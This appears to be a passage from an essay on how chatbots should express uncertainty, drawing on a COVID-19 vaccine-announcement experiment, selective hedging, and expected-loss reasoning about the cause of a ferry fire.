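A definite answer may later turn out to be wrong, even if a company expects users to prefer it. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when it does. In November 2020, they asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine. Half read an announcement that expressed certainty, and half read one that expressed uncertainty.

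| Part of the announcement | Certain version | Uncertain version |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 60% | Between 50% and 70% |
| Reason for the range | None needed | The data didn't allow a more precise estimate |
| Whether it would work for the listener | "a very good chance" | "a chance" |
| Lifting restrictions | "will be able to" | "may be able to" |

Everyone then imagined learning a week later that the most reliable research put the effectiveness nearer 40%.

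Right after the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so admitting uncertainty had not detectably lowered either. The new figure then lowered trust and willingness in both groups, but each fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had read the certain version. That group ended with clearly less trust in the representative than the other group, although the difference in final willingness to be vaccinated could have been due to chance.

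The new figure of 40% was 20 points below the certain estimate but only 10 points below the bottom of the uncertain range, so the uncertain announcement was less wrong as well as less certain. It also explained the uncertainty and promised less, and it's unclear from the experiment which of these differences protected trust. Participants read the "later" news within minutes, when the announcement was still fresh in their minds.

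Other studies give mixed results. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which expressing more uncertainty about a vaccine for an imaginary pandemic immediately reduced trust and willingness to be vaccinated. Doctors who express uncertainty in words can also lose some of their patients' confidence. But when people learned that a terrorist attack had happened, they found forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible and less to blame. A study of geological forecasts found no clear difference.

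*A comparative analysis of experienced uncertainties in relation to risk communication* cites experiments suggesting that addressing uncertainty may not persuade people to get vaccinated. That matters to a health department, but a chatbot's explanation of a ferry fire should be judged by whether readers end up with accurate beliefs, because it isn't meant to persuade them to do anything.

If the results of Batteux and colleagues carry over to chatbots, answer D should keep users' trust better than answer A when investigators blame a fuel leak, because the finding wouldn't contradict D. But a company loses trust over a contradicted answer only if users see the finding and remember what the chatbot told them. Everyone in the experiment saw the conflicting news, whereas many chatbot users never will, so the company may have little commercial reason to prefer D.

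### Why a warning on every answer doesn't help much

Another objection is that readers will learn to ignore hedges if they see them everywhere. ChatGPT already shows a general notice to check important facts, whatever the answer contains.

Hedges help readers decide what to check when a chatbot reserves them for the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose it gives 100 answers and ten are wrong. If it hedges all of them, a hedged answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, which readers could have assumed without the hedge. If it hedges 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones, a hedged answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one has a 2.5% chance.

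It isn't clear that frequent hedges make people less careful. In the 2024 medical experiment, people who saw "I'm not sure" on random answers seemed to become warier of the other answers too. But the experiment lasted only one session, and people who see the same warning every day for a year might react differently. Either reaction is a reason to hedge only the claims that are uncertain. If the cause of the fire is uncertain, a chatbot can say so and still give the name of the ferry without a hedge.

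### When people need a best guess

"Unknown" can be a poor answer for someone who has to act before the investigation ends. A passenger who smells smoke needs instructions and usually doesn't need to know the cause. A chatbot should start with advice from the crew or emergency services and leave the explanation for later.

An answer can give advice while admitting uncertainty. The uncertain vaccine announcement said there might be things nobody knew yet, but it also called the vaccine "the best available option". People who read it were as willing to take the vaccine as those who read the certain version. Safety authorities also act before they know the cause of a failure. In January 2013 the US aviation regulator grounded Boeing 787s after two battery failures, almost two years before the NTSB published the probable cause of the first one.

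A probability is more useful when the right action depends on the cause. Suppose a company runs a sister ship and is deciding whether to turn off its battery chargers for a week, at a cost of €5,000. If a battery caused the first fire, the company thinks there is a 1% chance of a similar fire on the sister ship that week, which would cost €10 million. With a 20% chance that the battery was to blame, the expected loss is:

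0.2 × 0.01 × €10,000,000 = €20,000

Turning off the chargers is worth it even though the battery probably didn't cause the fire, because any chance above 5% that it did is enough to justify turning them off. If the company heard only that the cause was unknown, it might do nothing. If it heard that a battery was definitely responsible, it might neglect the fuel lines, which are a more likely cause according to the record.

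When there are no precise figures, a ranked list can serve the same purpose. An engineer could use one to decide what to inspect first, for instance. But the most probable cause isn't always the most urgent. Arson is the least likely cause on the ferry list, but an arsonist could strike again that night, so a port might reasonably increase security before checking any fuel lines. The chatbot should explain that this is a precaution, or readers may take the extra guards as evidence of a crime.

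Probabilities and rankings need a record of similar events or other evidence that readers can inspect, and they need to leave room for explanations not listed. If a chatbot has nothing but anonymous posts, a figure such as "60% battery" would make the rumour look like research. Ranking private people as suspects would be worse, because it would accuse everyone on the list. In those cases, it is better to answer "nobody knows yet" and give the time and the name of whoever is investigating.
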